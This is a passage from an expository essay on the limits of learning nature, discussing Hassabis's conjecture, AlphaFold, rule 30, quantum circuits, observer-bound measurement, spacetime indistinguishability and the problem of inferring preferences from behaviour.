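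*Physics-Aware Learnability* (Bang and Cho, 2026) argues that real learners never face this problem, because instruments round their readings. Suppose an instrument measures lengths to the nearest millimetre, with no upper limit. The learner can take a sample and choose every possible reading up to the largest one in it. To capture at least 90% of the probability with 95% confidence, it needs 29 readings. It falls short only if all 29 are below the length at which the cumulative probability reaches 90%, which has a probability of less than 0.9²⁹, or about 4.7%.

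If the instrument has finitely many possible readings (for example, if it measures from 0 to 1 to three decimal places), the learner can choose all of them without seeing any data. Rounding changes the problem because each reading stands for infinitely many exact points. Bang and Cho accept that their result doesn't refute the earlier one, which still holds for a learner that can observe exact points. But the problem isn't a counterexample to the learning claim for a learner that observes only rounded readings.

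## Proteins, fluids and the conjecture that nature is learnable

People designed or imagined ciphers, Putnam's sequence and the halting box to be hard to predict. The learning claim might still be true of nature. Demis Hassabis, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for predicting the shapes of proteins, made a conjecture of this kind in his Nobel lecture. His slides, *Accelerating scientific discovery with AI* (Hassabis, 2024), propose that any pattern that exists in nature, or that nature can generate, "can be efficiently discovered and modelled by a classical learning algorithm". A classical algorithm runs on an ordinary computer instead of a quantum one.

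### Survival of the stablest

Hassabis's reason is that natural things have survived a kind of selection, which he calls "survival of the stablest" in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Demis Hassabis*. Evolution shapes living things, weathering shapes mountains, and planets have kept their orbits through a long series of disturbances. In an interview, *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), he infers that such things should contain some pattern a neural network could learn. Peirce had linked the order people find in the world to what matters to living beings, whereas Hassabis looks for the explanation in the things themselves.

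This argument works well for planets. One with a wildly irregular orbit would probably have hit something or left the solar system long ago, so those that remain move fairly predictably. It works less well for a mountain. A geologist can predict how steep a slope of loose rock can be, but not where each boulder on it came to rest, even though a boulder may stay put for as long as the slope does. The argument also leaves out short-lived patterns in nature, such as the eddies in a river.

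### Proteins, Go and squeezed liquids

The main evidence for the conjecture is AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins. A protein is a chain of smaller molecules, called amino acids, that folds into a three-dimensional shape. This shape largely determines what the protein does. A typical chain could take about 10³⁰⁰ shapes. A computer that checked 10³⁰ of them a second would need 10²⁷⁰ seconds, and the universe is about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds old. Yet proteins fold in milliseconds, so Hassabis concludes that something in the physics must guide the chain towards its final shape, and that a learner can pick up the same guidance from examples.

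AlphaFold learned from about 150,000 structures that biologists had worked out over several decades (170,000 in the lecture slides). In 2020 its second version predicted new structures to within about the width of an atom, and DeepMind has since used it on all 200 million or so known proteins. AlphaGo, an earlier DeepMind program, faced a similar problem in Go, which has about 10¹⁷⁰ possible positions. Hassabis says both systems did a huge amount of computing in advance to learn what is plausible, and could then search only a tiny fraction of the possibilities.

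His other example is Veo 3, a program that generates short videos. It learned from existing videos, and it produces convincing footage of liquids being squeezed in hydraulic presses. Hassabis remembers from his years as a games programmer that liquids were painfully hard to simulate. But a convincing video is easier to produce than a correct forecast, because the video only has to show a way water could spill, while a forecast has to match what one particular glass of water does. Hassabis compares Veo's physics to a child's intuitive understanding, and says its mistakes are hard to spot "at least at a glance".

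He accepts that the conjecture has limits. Factoring large numbers, like other abstract or man-made problems, may involve no pattern that a learner could use, which would put ciphers outside the conjecture. Chaotic systems, in which tiny differences at the start lead to unrelated outcomes, could be hard to model. He suspects that P ≠ NP, and he claims only approximate answers for proteins and Go.

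DeepMind also looks for problems with a huge space of possibilities, a clear goal to optimise, and either plenty of data or a good simulator. These criteria are sensible, but they make AlphaFold's success weak evidence about patterns for which data are scarce. AlphaFold also didn't have to learn everything from data, because its designers built in constraints from physics and evolution.

### Predicting when a pond will freeze

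A recent theorem comes close to the conjecture. *Learning with Simulators* (Voitovych, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) studies a learner that must label each item in a series before seeing the right answer. For example, the items could be daily temperatures, and the labels whether a certain pond freezes. A fixed rule determines the label, such as "the pond freezes below −2 °C", but the learner doesn't know the threshold.

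The learner can fail even at this if an opponent who knows the threshold picks the temperatures. The opponent can always choose a temperature in the range still in doubt, so the learner does no better than guessing. Voitovych and colleagues prove that the learner's share of mistakes falls towards zero if the temperatures instead come from a process that a program could run within a given polynomial time limit. Each temperature may depend on the earlier ones in any way, and the learner doesn't need to know the program. The method resembles Solomonoff's predictor with a time limit, since the learner practises on sequences from a mixture of all sufficiently fast programs.

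However, this learner only has to say whether the pond will freeze at today's temperature. It never has to predict tomorrow's temperature, and Voitovych and colleagues point out that the process behind the temperatures may be unlearnable if one-way functions exist. The theorem also requires the labelling rule to belong to a fairly simple class that the learner knows in advance, and assumes that the learner can quickly find a rule in that class that fits past examples. The theorem therefore supports the idea that an efficient learner can find simple, fixed relations in a complicated world, while Hassabis's conjecture also covers the complicated world itself.

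### Rule 30

Stephen Wolfram thinks that AI will never master all of science, because many natural processes are computationally irreducible. His favourite illustration is a *cellular automaton*, a row of cells that all change together at each step. In the automaton called rule 30, every cell is 0 or 1. If a cell and its right neighbour are both 0, the cell copies its left neighbour. Otherwise it becomes the opposite of its left neighbour. Here are the first few steps from a single 1:

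| Step | Row | Middle cell |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 000010000 | 1 |
| 1 | 000111000 | 1 |
| 2 | 001100100 | 0 |
| 3 | 011011110 | 1 |
| 4 | 110010001 | 1 |

These five rows show what follows from each of the eight combinations of three neighbouring cells, which is enough to work out the whole rule. *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (2026) even describes neural networks that have to infer missing combinations from their effects on later rows.

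The middle column, however, doesn't settle into a repeating cycle in the first billion steps, Wolfram (2019) reports in *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes*, but he had no proof that it never will. Finding the millionth value by running the automaton can take up to a trillion cell updates. Wolfram suspects that there is no much faster method, but this is also unproven. One of his three $10,000 prizes is for determining whether the work needed to find the *n*th value must grow at least in proportion to *n*, according to Silicon UK's *stephen wolfram announces 30000 in prizes in rule 30 contest*.

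Irreducibility alone doesn't refute Hassabis's conjecture. Running rule 30 for *n* steps takes at most about *n*² updates, which is efficient by the usual standard that the work grows no faster than a fixed power of *n*. Hassabis places cellular automata "right on the boundary" of his conjecture but thinks one can probably model them well enough by simulating them forward.

A bigger problem arises when an observer can't see the whole row. Suppose the starting row is a long series of coin tosses, and an observer who knows rule 30 sees only the middle column. The middle cell's next value depends on its left neighbour, which depended one step earlier on the cell to *its* left. Each new value therefore depends on a starting cell one place further left, which hasn't affected the column before. Since rule 30 always either copies or flips the left neighbour, the next value is equally likely to be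 0 or 1. To this observer the column is as random as quantum bits, even though the observer knows the simple rule that produces it. Chaotic systems in nature are similar. A longer forecast depends on finer details of the starting state, and eventually on details finer than anyone has measured.

Even complete information about the rule and the starting row may not be enough to predict what an automaton will eventually do. *On the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a network that learned another automaton, rule 110, by training on single steps. A network can learn this rule exactly, but no program can always determine whether a given pattern will ever appear. Rule 110 can carry out any computation, so such a program would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

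### Pockets of predictability

Wolfram expects AI to find new shortcuts through parts of irreducible processes. In *Can AI Solve Science?*, he describes training a neural network with about 800,000 parameters on 32 million examples of a cellular automaton with both simple and complicated regions. Given the first half of a new example, the network usually continued the simple regions correctly and the complicated ones only roughly. Another network predicted the simpler paths of three bodies moving under gravity, but did badly on the complicated ones. Both networks were small, so their failures are weak evidence of what a much larger one could do.

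He suspects that AlphaFold works partly by matching pieces of a protein to pieces in its training data, and partly by using regularities nobody had noticed. He also thinks the task is easier than it sounds, because people mainly care whether the overall shape is right. On his account, AlphaFold found a pocket of predictability in protein folding, so its success doesn't guarantee that it will work on proteins unlike those it learned from.

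A newer DeepMind system searches for such pockets directly. The Russian news report *ИИ Google DeepMind самостоятельно вывел и доказал математические закономерности* (2026) describes how it studied Turing machines (simple abstract computers) with six internal states. The system looked for repeating structures in each machine's behaviour, guessed a rule for skipping many steps at once, and proved the rule in a form that a computer could check. It did this for 11 machines with no previously documented analysis. Nobody yet knows whether any of the 11 ever halts, which is the main question about these machines.

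### A formula hidden by noise

Some patterns follow a short, easily computed formula that cannot be identified from the available data. In *Fundamental limits to learning closed-form mathematical models from data*, Fajardo-Fontiveros, Reichardt and colleagues (2022) generated data from two formulas, each with two inputs. They calculated a formula's value at 25 to 400 random points and added a random error to each value. A program then searched for the formula that gave the shortest total description of the data, counting both the formula and the errors it left. If any formula gave a shorter description than the true one, they counted the true one as unlearnable from those data.

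For one formula they made 40 datasets of 100 points at each level of noise. When the noise was low, the program always favoured the true formula. When the standard deviation of the errors reached about 0.6, it began to favour a different formula in some datasets, and above 2 it did so in nearly all of them. Above about 3, most of the formulas it favoured were trivial, such as one that gives the same number for every input.

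A simplified calculation shows why there is a threshold. Suppose the true formula's values have a standard deviation of 1, and the formula takes 20 more bits to write down than a constant. With *N* points and noise of standard deviation *s*, using the formula instead of the constant shortens the description of the errors by about (*N*/2) log₂(1 + 1/*s*²) bits.

| Noise (*s*) | Bits saved with 100 points | Bits saved with 400 points |
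|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 116 | 464 |
| 1 | 50 | 200 |
| 2 | 16 | 64 |
| 5 | 3 | 11 |

With 100 points, the true formula shortens the description of the data by more than the 20 bits needed to state it when the noise is 1, but not when it is 2. With 400 points, it does so even when the noise is 2. Roughly, four times as many points let a learner cope with twice as much noise, so no finite amount of noise makes a formula permanently unlearnable. But a scientist studying a rare event may never get the extra points. The threshold also applies only to learning from the data alone, and someone with a good theory might recognise the formula from fewer points.

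Failing to find the correct formula made the predictions only slightly worse, mainly near the threshold. Well above it, they were still about as accurate as the noise allowed, because the noise was much larger than any error in the formula. Fajardo-Fontiveros and colleagues also trained small neural networks on the same data. The networks predicted as well as possible when the noise was high, but stopped improving as it fell, whereas the formula search's predictions became nearly perfect.

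### Orbits without gravity

A learner can also predict very well from clean data without finding the law. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on ten million simulated solar systems, giving it only the positions of the sun and planets over time. Its predictions for new solar systems accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position.

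They then trained the transformer further to output the force on each planet, and searched for a formula that matched its answers. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. For one sample of solar systems, the best match was the cosine of the cosine of 2.19 times one of the masses. The search found a different wrong formula for each of four other samples. It found Newton's law every time when applied to a comparison model that was directly given the masses, relative positions and velocities.

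*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced part of this failure to the form of the data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given the transformer a separate symbol for each, with nothing to indicate which intervals were next to each other. Liu and colleagues instead used ordinary numbers and a simpler set of orbits, and added noise to the training data so that small errors would not build up. They also varied how many past positions the transformer could use.

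When the transformer was given 100 past positions, its internal values encoded the size and shape of each planet's ellipse almost perfectly, but the force only approximately. When it was given two, the reverse was true. Liu and colleagues compare the long-memory version to Johannes Kepler, who found that planets move in ellipses, and the short-memory version to Newton, who explained why. The long-memory version made better long-range predictions, because fitting a whole curve is less sensitive to noise than calculating the force at each moment.

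This rebuts the suggestion that transformers cannot represent Newton's law, but the machine discovered little on its own. Liu and colleagues chose two positions because they already knew that Newton's equation needs only two, and they found the force inside the network because they knew to look for it. Neither version produced an equation. The more accurate version was the Keplerian one, so better prediction doesn't always lead towards the deeper law.

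### Pockets that should no longer hold ATP

AlphaFold 3 predicts how proteins fit together with other molecules, including drugs. Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, tested it and three similar programs by changing proteins in ways that should spoil the fit. One of the proteins normally holds ATP, a negatively charged molecule that carries energy in cells, in a pocket with several positive charges. In separate tests, they replaced the 11 amino acids that touch the ATP with the smallest amino acid, with a bulky one that should fill the pocket, or with ones whose properties differed as much as possible from the originals.

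All four programs still put the ATP in or near its old pocket, sometimes with atoms overlapping. When the researchers made the same kinds of change to 285 protein complexes, AlphaFold 3 kept more than half of its originally correct placements.

To find out what should have happened, Masters and colleagues simulated the physics. ATP had a 61% chance of being in the original pocket and a 42% chance of being in the pocket with the smallest amino acids, so leaving it there in that case was not clearly wrong. With the bulky or dissimilar amino acids, the chance fell to zero. These results come from a simulation rather than a laboratory experiment, but they agree with basic chemistry.

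The researchers have a plausible explanation. Most of these programs rely heavily on databases of related proteins, and a protein with 11 changes still has the same closest relatives, so the program receives much the same information as before. The programs did respond to some changes. When the researchers modified a sugar step by step so that it should no longer bind, one program moved it out of its pocket immediately and AlphaFold 3 did so gradually.

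Other work suggests that these programs depend on familiar examples. *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods* found that their accuracy is strongly related to how closely a test case resembles the training data. *The physical foundation beneath protein generative modeling* (2026) notes that the programs tend to do worse on longer proteins, although the physics is the same. Predictions can still be useful when the physics is imperfect. According to *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes*, earlier searches for new molecules that bind to proteins did about as well with AlphaFold 2's predicted structures as with experimental ones.

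Hassabis's conjecture covers any pattern that nature can generate, including the altered proteins, since a cell could make them. His reason for it, "survival of the stablest", covers only patterns that have gone through selection, and the altered pockets never did. A defender could rightly say that this reason gives no grounds for expecting the pockets to be learnable, but the conjecture would still cover them.

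### What "learned" should mean

The conjecture is most plausible if learning something only means predicting it about as well as possible in familiar conditions. By that standard, the transformer learned the orbits, and AlphaFold has learned a great deal about natural proteins. But a fair coin is also learnable by that standard, as is rule 30's middle column for an observer who sees nothing else, so meeting the standard is not always evidence of order in nature.

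Requiring a learner to state the law would be too strict. A sailor can learn how a boat responds to wind without being able to write down any equations. Stating the law isn't enough for prediction either, as rule 30 shows. Finding a law and working out its consequences are also different skills, and a striking recent AI result in physics is an example of working out consequences. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that in October 2026 an OpenAI model proved that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, is mathematically well founded. Physicists had supplied the equations decades earlier. Fajardo-Fontiveros and colleagues' program did find formulas from data, but only when the formulas were fairly simple and the noise was low enough.

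A better standard is whether the learner's predictions remain good when something changes, such as the mass of a star or the amino acids in a protein pocket. By this standard, the evidence for the conjecture is mixed. Liu and colleagues speculate that a network with a Newtonian model would do better on unfamiliar cases than one that fits curves. The protein programs' predictions adjust to some changes but not to others that should matter.

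Hassabis's own plans require this kind of learning. He hopes to build a simulated cell on which biologists could try experiments before doing them in a laboratory. An experiment deliberately changes something in the cell, so a simulation accurate only for undisturbed cells would be of little use to them.

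## Quantum measurements and spacetime seen from inside

An observer who is part of the world learns about it only by interacting with it and from the signals that happen to arrive. Nobody can stop the real world, copy it and read off the position of every molecule, as a biologist could with a simulated cell. Physicists and philosophers have proved several limits on what an observer inside the world can find out.

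A limit of this kind need not affect the learning claim, which covers only what an agent can observe. The claim can still hold if there are things an agent could model but never observes, and only something observable but unlearnable would count against it.

### Quantum circuits that look random

A qubit is the quantum counterpart of a bit. A quantum circuit changes the state of many qubits in layers, each made up of operations on small groups of qubits, which in this case are neighbours. The number of layers is the circuit's depth, which corresponds roughly to how long particles in a natural system have been interacting. A completely random circuit, which is equally likely to carry out any possible operation on *n* qubits, needs a depth that grows exponentially with *n*.

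In *Random unitaries in extremely low depth*, Schuster, Haferkamp and Huang (2025) prove that a far shallower circuit can look just as random. They divide a line of qubits into patches and apply a small random circuit to patches 1 and 2 together, another to patches 3 and 4, and so on. Then they do the same with patches 2 and 3, patches 4 and 5, and so on.

Each patch must contain at least log₂(*nk*²/*ε*) qubits, where *n* is the total number of qubits, *k* is the number of times an experiment may use the circuit, and *ε* limits how well any such experiment can distinguish the circuit from a completely random one. With *k* = 1,000 and *ε* = 0.01, a circuit of a thousand qubits needs patches of at least 37 qubits, and a circuit of a million qubits needs patches of at least 47.

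This result needs no unproved assumption, but the required depth grows with the number of uses. A second result covers every efficient quantum experiment, at a depth that grows only as a fixed power of the logarithm of *n*. It assumes that no quantum algorithm can quickly solve learning with errors, the problem of recovering hidden numbers from equations that contain small random errors. Learning with errors is one of the lattice problems without extra structure.

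Ordinary bits cannot hide a circuit's shallowness in this way. If each layer lets a bit affect only its neighbours, the first of *n* bits cannot affect the last in fewer than *n* − 1 layers. An experimenter could run the circuit on two inputs that differ only in the first bit and see that the last bit stays the same. Physics Today's *Quantum states can be scrambled extremely quickly* (2025) explains why this test fails with qubits. Two similar inputs may still give similar outputs, but the experimenter can see the similarity only with the right measurement. There are exponentially many possible measurements, and most give random results.

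Haferkamp told the magazine that two years earlier he would have "emphatically said no" to the idea, because a shallow circuit cannot produce nearly as much entanglement (a kind of correlation that only quantum systems have) as a completely random one. He had overlooked that no feasible experiment can detect the difference.

### Time, connections and phases

If a shallow circuit and a very deep one both look completely random, an experimenter cannot tell how long a system has been evolving. She also cannot always tell which parts of the system affect one another directly, because a circuit with only local connections can look the same as one that also has weak long-range connections.

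The same argument applies to topological order, a pattern of entanglement that distinguishes some phases of matter from others. Shallow local circuits can neither create nor destroy it. Schuster and colleagues take one state with topological order and one without, and apply a random-looking shallow circuit to each. Only the first state has topological order afterwards, but no efficient experiment can distinguish either state from a completely random one. Therefore no efficient experiment can distinguish the two from each other, and no efficient method can recognise topological order in every case.

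These limits depend on what the experimenter can do. Some laboratories can make a quantum system evolve backwards, which is enough to reveal long-range connections. The experimenter sets each qubit to a known random state, runs the circuit backwards, flips one qubit, runs the circuit forwards and measures all the qubits. Without the flip, the two runs would cancel out. If all the connections are local, the flip can affect only nearby qubits, so a change in a distant qubit shows that there is a long-range connection.

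Each run reveals one of these connections with a probability of at least ⅔ sin² *θ*, where *θ* is their strength. For a strength of 0.1 that is about 0.7%, so 450 runs give a 95% chance of success, whatever the number of qubits. Running the circuit backwards helps this experimenter much as a clock helped Papazov and Flammarion's robot.

Being able to store quantum states also helps. Suppose an experimenter receives copies of a 100-qubit state that is either one particular random state or complete noise. If she has to measure each copy separately, she needs on the order of 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, measurements to tell which it is. If she can store copies and measure them together in pairs, a few measurements are enough.

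### Which states are hard to recognise

*Hardness of recognizing phases of matter* (Schuster, Kufel and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument to many other phases, including some kinds of magnetism. Under the same assumption about learning with errors, it proves that the computing time needed to recognise a phase can grow exponentially with the correlation range, the greatest distance at which parts of the system are still noticeably correlated. Existing brute-force methods achieve this rate, so no method can do much better in general. The paper also proves a similar result for phases of purely classical systems, using different techniques.

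These results concern the worst case. People easily recognise liquids, solids and most magnets. In a typical physical model, the energy is a sum of terms that each involve a few neighbouring particles, but for the states in the proof, the terms involve more particles as the correlation range grows. Nobody knows whether systems with ordinary short-range interactions have phases that are this hard to recognise.

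Some systems cannot scramble this quickly. Other researchers have proved that shallow circuits with a continuous symmetry, such as the one associated with conservation of electric charge, cannot look completely random. In Caltech's *Quantum chaos kicks in sooner than previously thought*, Huang adds that quantum systems restricted to real numbers cannot scramble this quickly either.

In the hard cases, the phase is modellable because it follows from a short description of the state, but an efficient experimenter who cannot reverse the circuit cannot observe it. The same is true of the evolution time and the connections, so none of them counts against the claim that whatever is observable is learnable.

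She does, however, observe the results of her measurements. Schuster, Haferkamp and Huang prove that the results from a shallow random circuit can be far from evenly distributed even though no efficient algorithm can tell them from coin tosses from the results alone. Someone who knew the circuit and had enough computing power could predict them better than chance. The results are therefore observable but not fully learnable for an efficient learner, like the output of a cryptographic generator. The advantage of knowing the circuit can be very small, though. For a completely random circuit, it averages about 0.6 bits per string of results, however long the string is.

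### An observer made of particles

Observers can face limits similar to those of these experimenters even in a world with no quantum effects or chance. *Epistemic horizons from deterministic laws* (Fankhauser, Gonda and De les Coves, 2025) describes such a world in its *nomic toy theory*. The world contains classical particles whose exact positions and momenta change according to deterministic laws. An observer is also made of particles. Its knowledge consists only of their positions, which work like pointers on a dial, and it has no direct access to their momenta. It measures an object by interacting with it so that a pointer's final position depends on the object's state.

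Suppose an object starts at position 3 with momentum 5. The observer has two pointers, both at position 0, and does not know that their momenta are 4 and 1. It uses the first pointer to measure the object's momentum and the second to measure the object's position.

| | Object's position | Object's momentum | First pointer | Second pointer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 3 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| After the first measurement | 7 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
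| After the second measurement | 7 | 4 | 5 | 7 |

The first pointer correctly shows a momentum of 5, but the interaction shifts the object's position by the pointer's momentum, from 3 to 7. The second pointer correctly shows the new position, but its momentum of 1 reduces the object's momentum to 4. The observer now knows the object's exact position and momentum between the measurements, but not its original position or final momentum.

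The observer could try to correct for the first shift by measuring the first pointer's momentum beforehand with a third pointer. But this would shift the first pointer's position by the third pointer's unknown momentum, and a fourth pointer would create the same problem.

Fankhauser and colleagues prove that an observer of this kind can learn several quantities together exactly when each pair has a *Poisson bracket* of zero. In classical mechanics, every quantity generates a type of motion, and the Poisson bracket of two quantities is the rate at which one changes under the motion that the other generates. Momentum generates a shift in position, so the bracket of a particle's position and momentum is not zero, and the observer cannot learn both together.

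The observer can learn the position of one particle and the momentum of another, because shifting the second does not move the first. It can also learn both the separation between two particles on a line and their total momentum. Total momentum generates an equal shift in both particles, which leaves the separation unchanged. In general, the observer can learn at most half of the independent quantities that make up an object's state.

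### What the observer knows beforehand

The proof assumes that the observer knows its pointers' starting positions but not their momenta. Fankhauser and colleagues point out that traditional accounts, which allow arbitrarily precise classical measurements, assume that the apparatus's momentum is known. In a follow-up, *The View from Within*, Gonda, Fankhauser and De les Coves (2026) vary what the observer knows about its pointers at the start, what it records at the end and what it is trying to learn.

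In nine of the 27 combinations, the observer keeps no record and so learns nothing. The table gives the other 18. "Half" means that the observer can learn only quantities whose brackets are zero. A measurement is repeatable if a second observer who immediately repeats it gets the same answer.

| Observer records | Known about pointers at the start | Can learn object's state before | Can learn object's state after | Can learn by repeatable measurement |
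|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positions | Nothing | Half | Nothing | Nothing |
| Positions | Positions | Half | Half | Half |
| Positions | Everything | All | All | All |
| Its full state | Nothing | All | Nothing | Nothing |
| Its full state | Positions | All | All | Half |
| Its full state | Everything | All | All | All |

In the fourth row, the observer learns the past by swapping states with the object. This is like taking a letter out of an envelope and replacing it with a random sheet of paper. The observer has the letter, but the next person to open the envelope learns nothing about what the letter said.

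The result in the fifth row corrects the earlier paper, which suggested that an observer with direct access to its own full state would escape the limit. Such an observer can learn everything about the object's past with one type of interaction and everything about its state afterwards with another. But if the measurement has to be repeatable, the observer can still learn only half.

The limit disappears if the observer starts out knowing everything about its pointers. Even an observer that records only positions can then learn an object's full state by using two pointers for each particle. But no process in the theory can narrow down a pointer's possible starting states, so the observer cannot gain this knowledge through better preparation. Gonda and colleagues leave open where fully known pointers might come from, but suggest that the answer may involve the low entropy of the initial conditions.

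The limit in the second row matches one that the physicist Robert Spekkens simply assumed in an earlier toy theory, which reproduces part of quantum theory. This match makes it more plausible that some quantum uncertainty comes from observers being physical systems, but it isn't evidence that all of it does. The toy theory also includes only a simple class of classical motions.

The object's complete state is also modellable but unobservable, because the theory describes it exactly but half of the information never reaches the observer's record. The pointer readings are harder to classify. If the observer in the first table measured momentum again with a fresh pointer, the pointer would show 4, but the observer could not have predicted from its record that it would show 4 rather than 5. Someone outside the world who knew every particle's state could have predicted the reading, so by that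 standard it is observable but unlearnable. Compared with other observers in the same position, however, this one may already be predicting as well as possible, as people do with a fair coin.

### A question about its own answer

In *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*, Wolpert (2017) derives limits that do not depend on the laws of physics. They would hold even in a finite, classical universe without chaos, or for agents that could signal faster than light. He defines an *inference device* as anything that can answer yes-or-no questions about the universe, whether by observing, predicting, remembering or controlling. To infer a quantity, the device must be able to answer correctly, for each possible value, whether the quantity has that value.

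No device can infer every quantity. Suppose a forecaster has to answer the question "Will this card say no?" by writing "yes" or "no" on the card. Either answer would be wrong. Wolpert develops his theorems from the liar paradox, in which a sentence is false if it is true.

Anyone can read the card afterwards, so it shows something observable that one agent cannot correctly predict. But like Putnam's sequence, it works only against the agent it was designed for, and someone else could predict what will be on the card. It is also weaker evidence against the learning claim than Putnam's argument, because a forecaster who has decided to write "yes" may know what will be on the card even though she cannot use the card to report it.

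### The shape of spacetime

In relativity, a spacetime is the entire history of a universe, made up of events. Nothing travels faster than light, so an observer can receive signals only from events in her *past light cone*, those from which light or something slower could have reached her. *The Universe Is Unknowable From Within It* (Manchak, 2025) argues that even combining observations from every place and time would not determine the universe's overall shape.

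His argument uses a definition by the philosopher David Malament. One spacetime is *observationally indistinguishable* from another if every past light cone in the first has an exact copy somewhere in the second. So every observer in the first has a counterpart in the second who has seen the same things. Malament conjectured that almost every spacetime is observationally indistinguishable from a different one, and Manchak proved it in 2009.

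Each past light cone can be pictured as a photograph of part of universe A. No photograph shows all of A, but an infinite series of them covers it, and everything that any observer sees appears in at least one of them. The construction joins infinitely many copies of A into a chain. A wormhole connects the first copy, at a place outside the first photograph, to the second copy. Another connects the second copy, at a place outside the second photograph, to the third, and so on forever. The region shown in each photograph stays intact somewhere along the chain. The result is universe B, which contains a match for every photograph taken in A but also has infinitely many wormholes that A lacks.

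The proof fails if some event has all of spacetime in its past light cone. Manchak calls such an event a *God point*. General relativity allows universes with God points, but those universes also allow a kind of time travel.

The definition compares the photographs with B one at a time, so it doesn't rule out reconstructing A by fitting the photographs together where they overlap. But this would require all the photographs, the way they overlap and an assurance that no others exist. Nobody inside A could have all of this without being at a God point.

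One objection is that nobody would take B seriously. Manchak accepts that the chain is artificial, but replies that a single example is enough to refute the idea that all possible observations would settle the matter. Assuming that the laws of physics are the same everywhere would not settle it either, because the wormholes leave the local properties of spacetime unchanged.

Cosmologists can rule out B by assuming that the part of the universe they see is typical of the whole, or by preferring simpler universes. Both may be sensible, but the observations cannot justify either.

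The people who live in A can therefore model its overall shape but can't observe it. This doesn't count against the learning claim, because nothing any of them ever observes depends on whether they live in A or B. Some people in B, however, could come across a wormhole. Until then, a traveller there might have seen exactly what someone in A sees, and she could not have learned from it that the wormhole was there. This is Hume's problem of induction again, as with laws of physics that suddenly change.

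## Other minds, consciousness and the limits of our concepts

The people in Manchak's universe cannot learn its overall shape because they receive no sign of it. By contrast, everyone notices other people's wishes and their own consciousness every day. Yet behaviour may not be enough to determine what a person wants, and some philosophers think humans lack the concepts to explain how a brain produces experience.

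### Tea or coffee

A machine sells tea and coffee, and a woman buys tea. Inferring that she wanted tea requires an assumption about how her wants lead to her choices. If she wants exactly one of the two drinks, she could be following any of four rules.

| Her rule | Buys this if she wants tea | Buys this if she wants coffee |
|---|---|---|
| Buy what she wants | Tea | Coffee |
| Buy what she doesn't want | Coffee | Tea |
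| Always buy tea | Tea | Tea |
| Always buy coffee | Coffee | Coffee |

Her purchase rules out four of the eight combinations. She wants tea in two of the remaining four and coffee in the other two, so an observer who began by treating all eight as equally likely has learned nothing about which drink she wants.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove a general version of this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They call the rule that turns a goal into behaviour a *planner*, and they assume the observer knows exactly what a person would do in every situation. Every possible goal still fits that behaviour, because it can be paired with a planner that ignores the goal and produces the same behaviour anyway, like the rule "always buy tea".

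One natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces it, and they find that some absurd explanations are about as short as possible. One is that the person has no goals and just does what she does. Another is that her only goal is to do what she does at every moment. The program for either needs to be little longer than a description of her behaviour, which every correct explanation has to reproduce.

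A realistic explanation would have to describe her mistakes as well as her goals. For example, irrelevant numbers can influence how much people will pay for something, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that details like these, and judgements about what counts as a mistake, make the realistic explanation longer than the absurd ones. They offer this part as a conjecture.

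They do prove that simplicity barely separates a realistic explanation of a person's behaviour from one that reverses both the person's goals and their skill, so that they want the opposite of everything and are consistently bad at getting it. Even a small difference in length can matter. If each extra bit halves an explanation's weight, ten bits change the odds by a factor of 1,024. But a program that picks the worst option is about as short as one that picks the best, so there is no general reason to expect the difference to favour the realistic explanation.

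### How people manage

People constantly judge what others want, and their judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation. Suppose an observer at the drinks machine is 90% sure that the woman buys what she wants, and divides the other 10% equally among the other three rules. Her purchase then raises the probability that she wants tea from 50% to about 93%, but only because of what the observer assumed beforehand.

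Even with sensible assumptions, one choice can be ambiguous. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a hand that loses only if Bob has four tens. She can call, in which case the better hand wins the money, or fold. She calls, which fits two goals that are exact opposites in this hand. She may want the money and have worked out that four tens are unlikely, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and believe, because he seems confident, that he has them.

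An observer could watch what Alice does when she knows Bob's cards, but interpreting her behavior also requires assumptions about her. The observer could also look inside her head. If she were a program, a line of code that estimated her chance of winning from the cards would suggest that she wanted the money, provided the variable called "cards" really stood for the cards. With a brain, the observer would have to work out what each part stands for.

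In the comments on Armstrong's *How an alien theory of mind might be unlearnable*, a reader objects that he knows his own preferences, so a perfect simulation of his brain must contain them. Armstrong replies that preferences are an interpretation of a system, not a fact about it. Knowing the brain's structure would reduce the number of assumptions needed, but some would remain.

If Armstrong is right, preferences are not a counterexample to the learning claim. The observer in the theorem already predicts everything the person will do, and the only open question is how to describe it. If the reader is right that preferences are facts, the theorem still shows that behaviour alone doesn't determine them, which makes it doubtful that anyone observes another person's preferences at all. In both cases, the theorem counts against the stronger claim that an agent which can predict something perfectly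 must also understand it.

### An alien who trusts outbursts

Armstrong asks in his post whether humans could learn how an alien mind works. Since we have no aliens to study, he imagines an alien anthropologist studying humans. She notices that people say different things in public than in private, and when emotional than when calm. In her own species, the sincere statements are roughly the public, emotional ones, so she assumes the same is true of humans. The evidence seems to support her, since people praise the powerful in public, mock them in private, and then behave as if the praise were sincere.

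Correcting her is difficult. If someone takes her aside and calmly explains the mistake, she treats this as small talk and politely agrees. If people stage emotional public speeches about the sincerity of private conversation, the speeches seem odd to her, and other people contradict them. She correctly concludes that calmly planned emotional speeches are insincere too, which makes her theory harder to correct.

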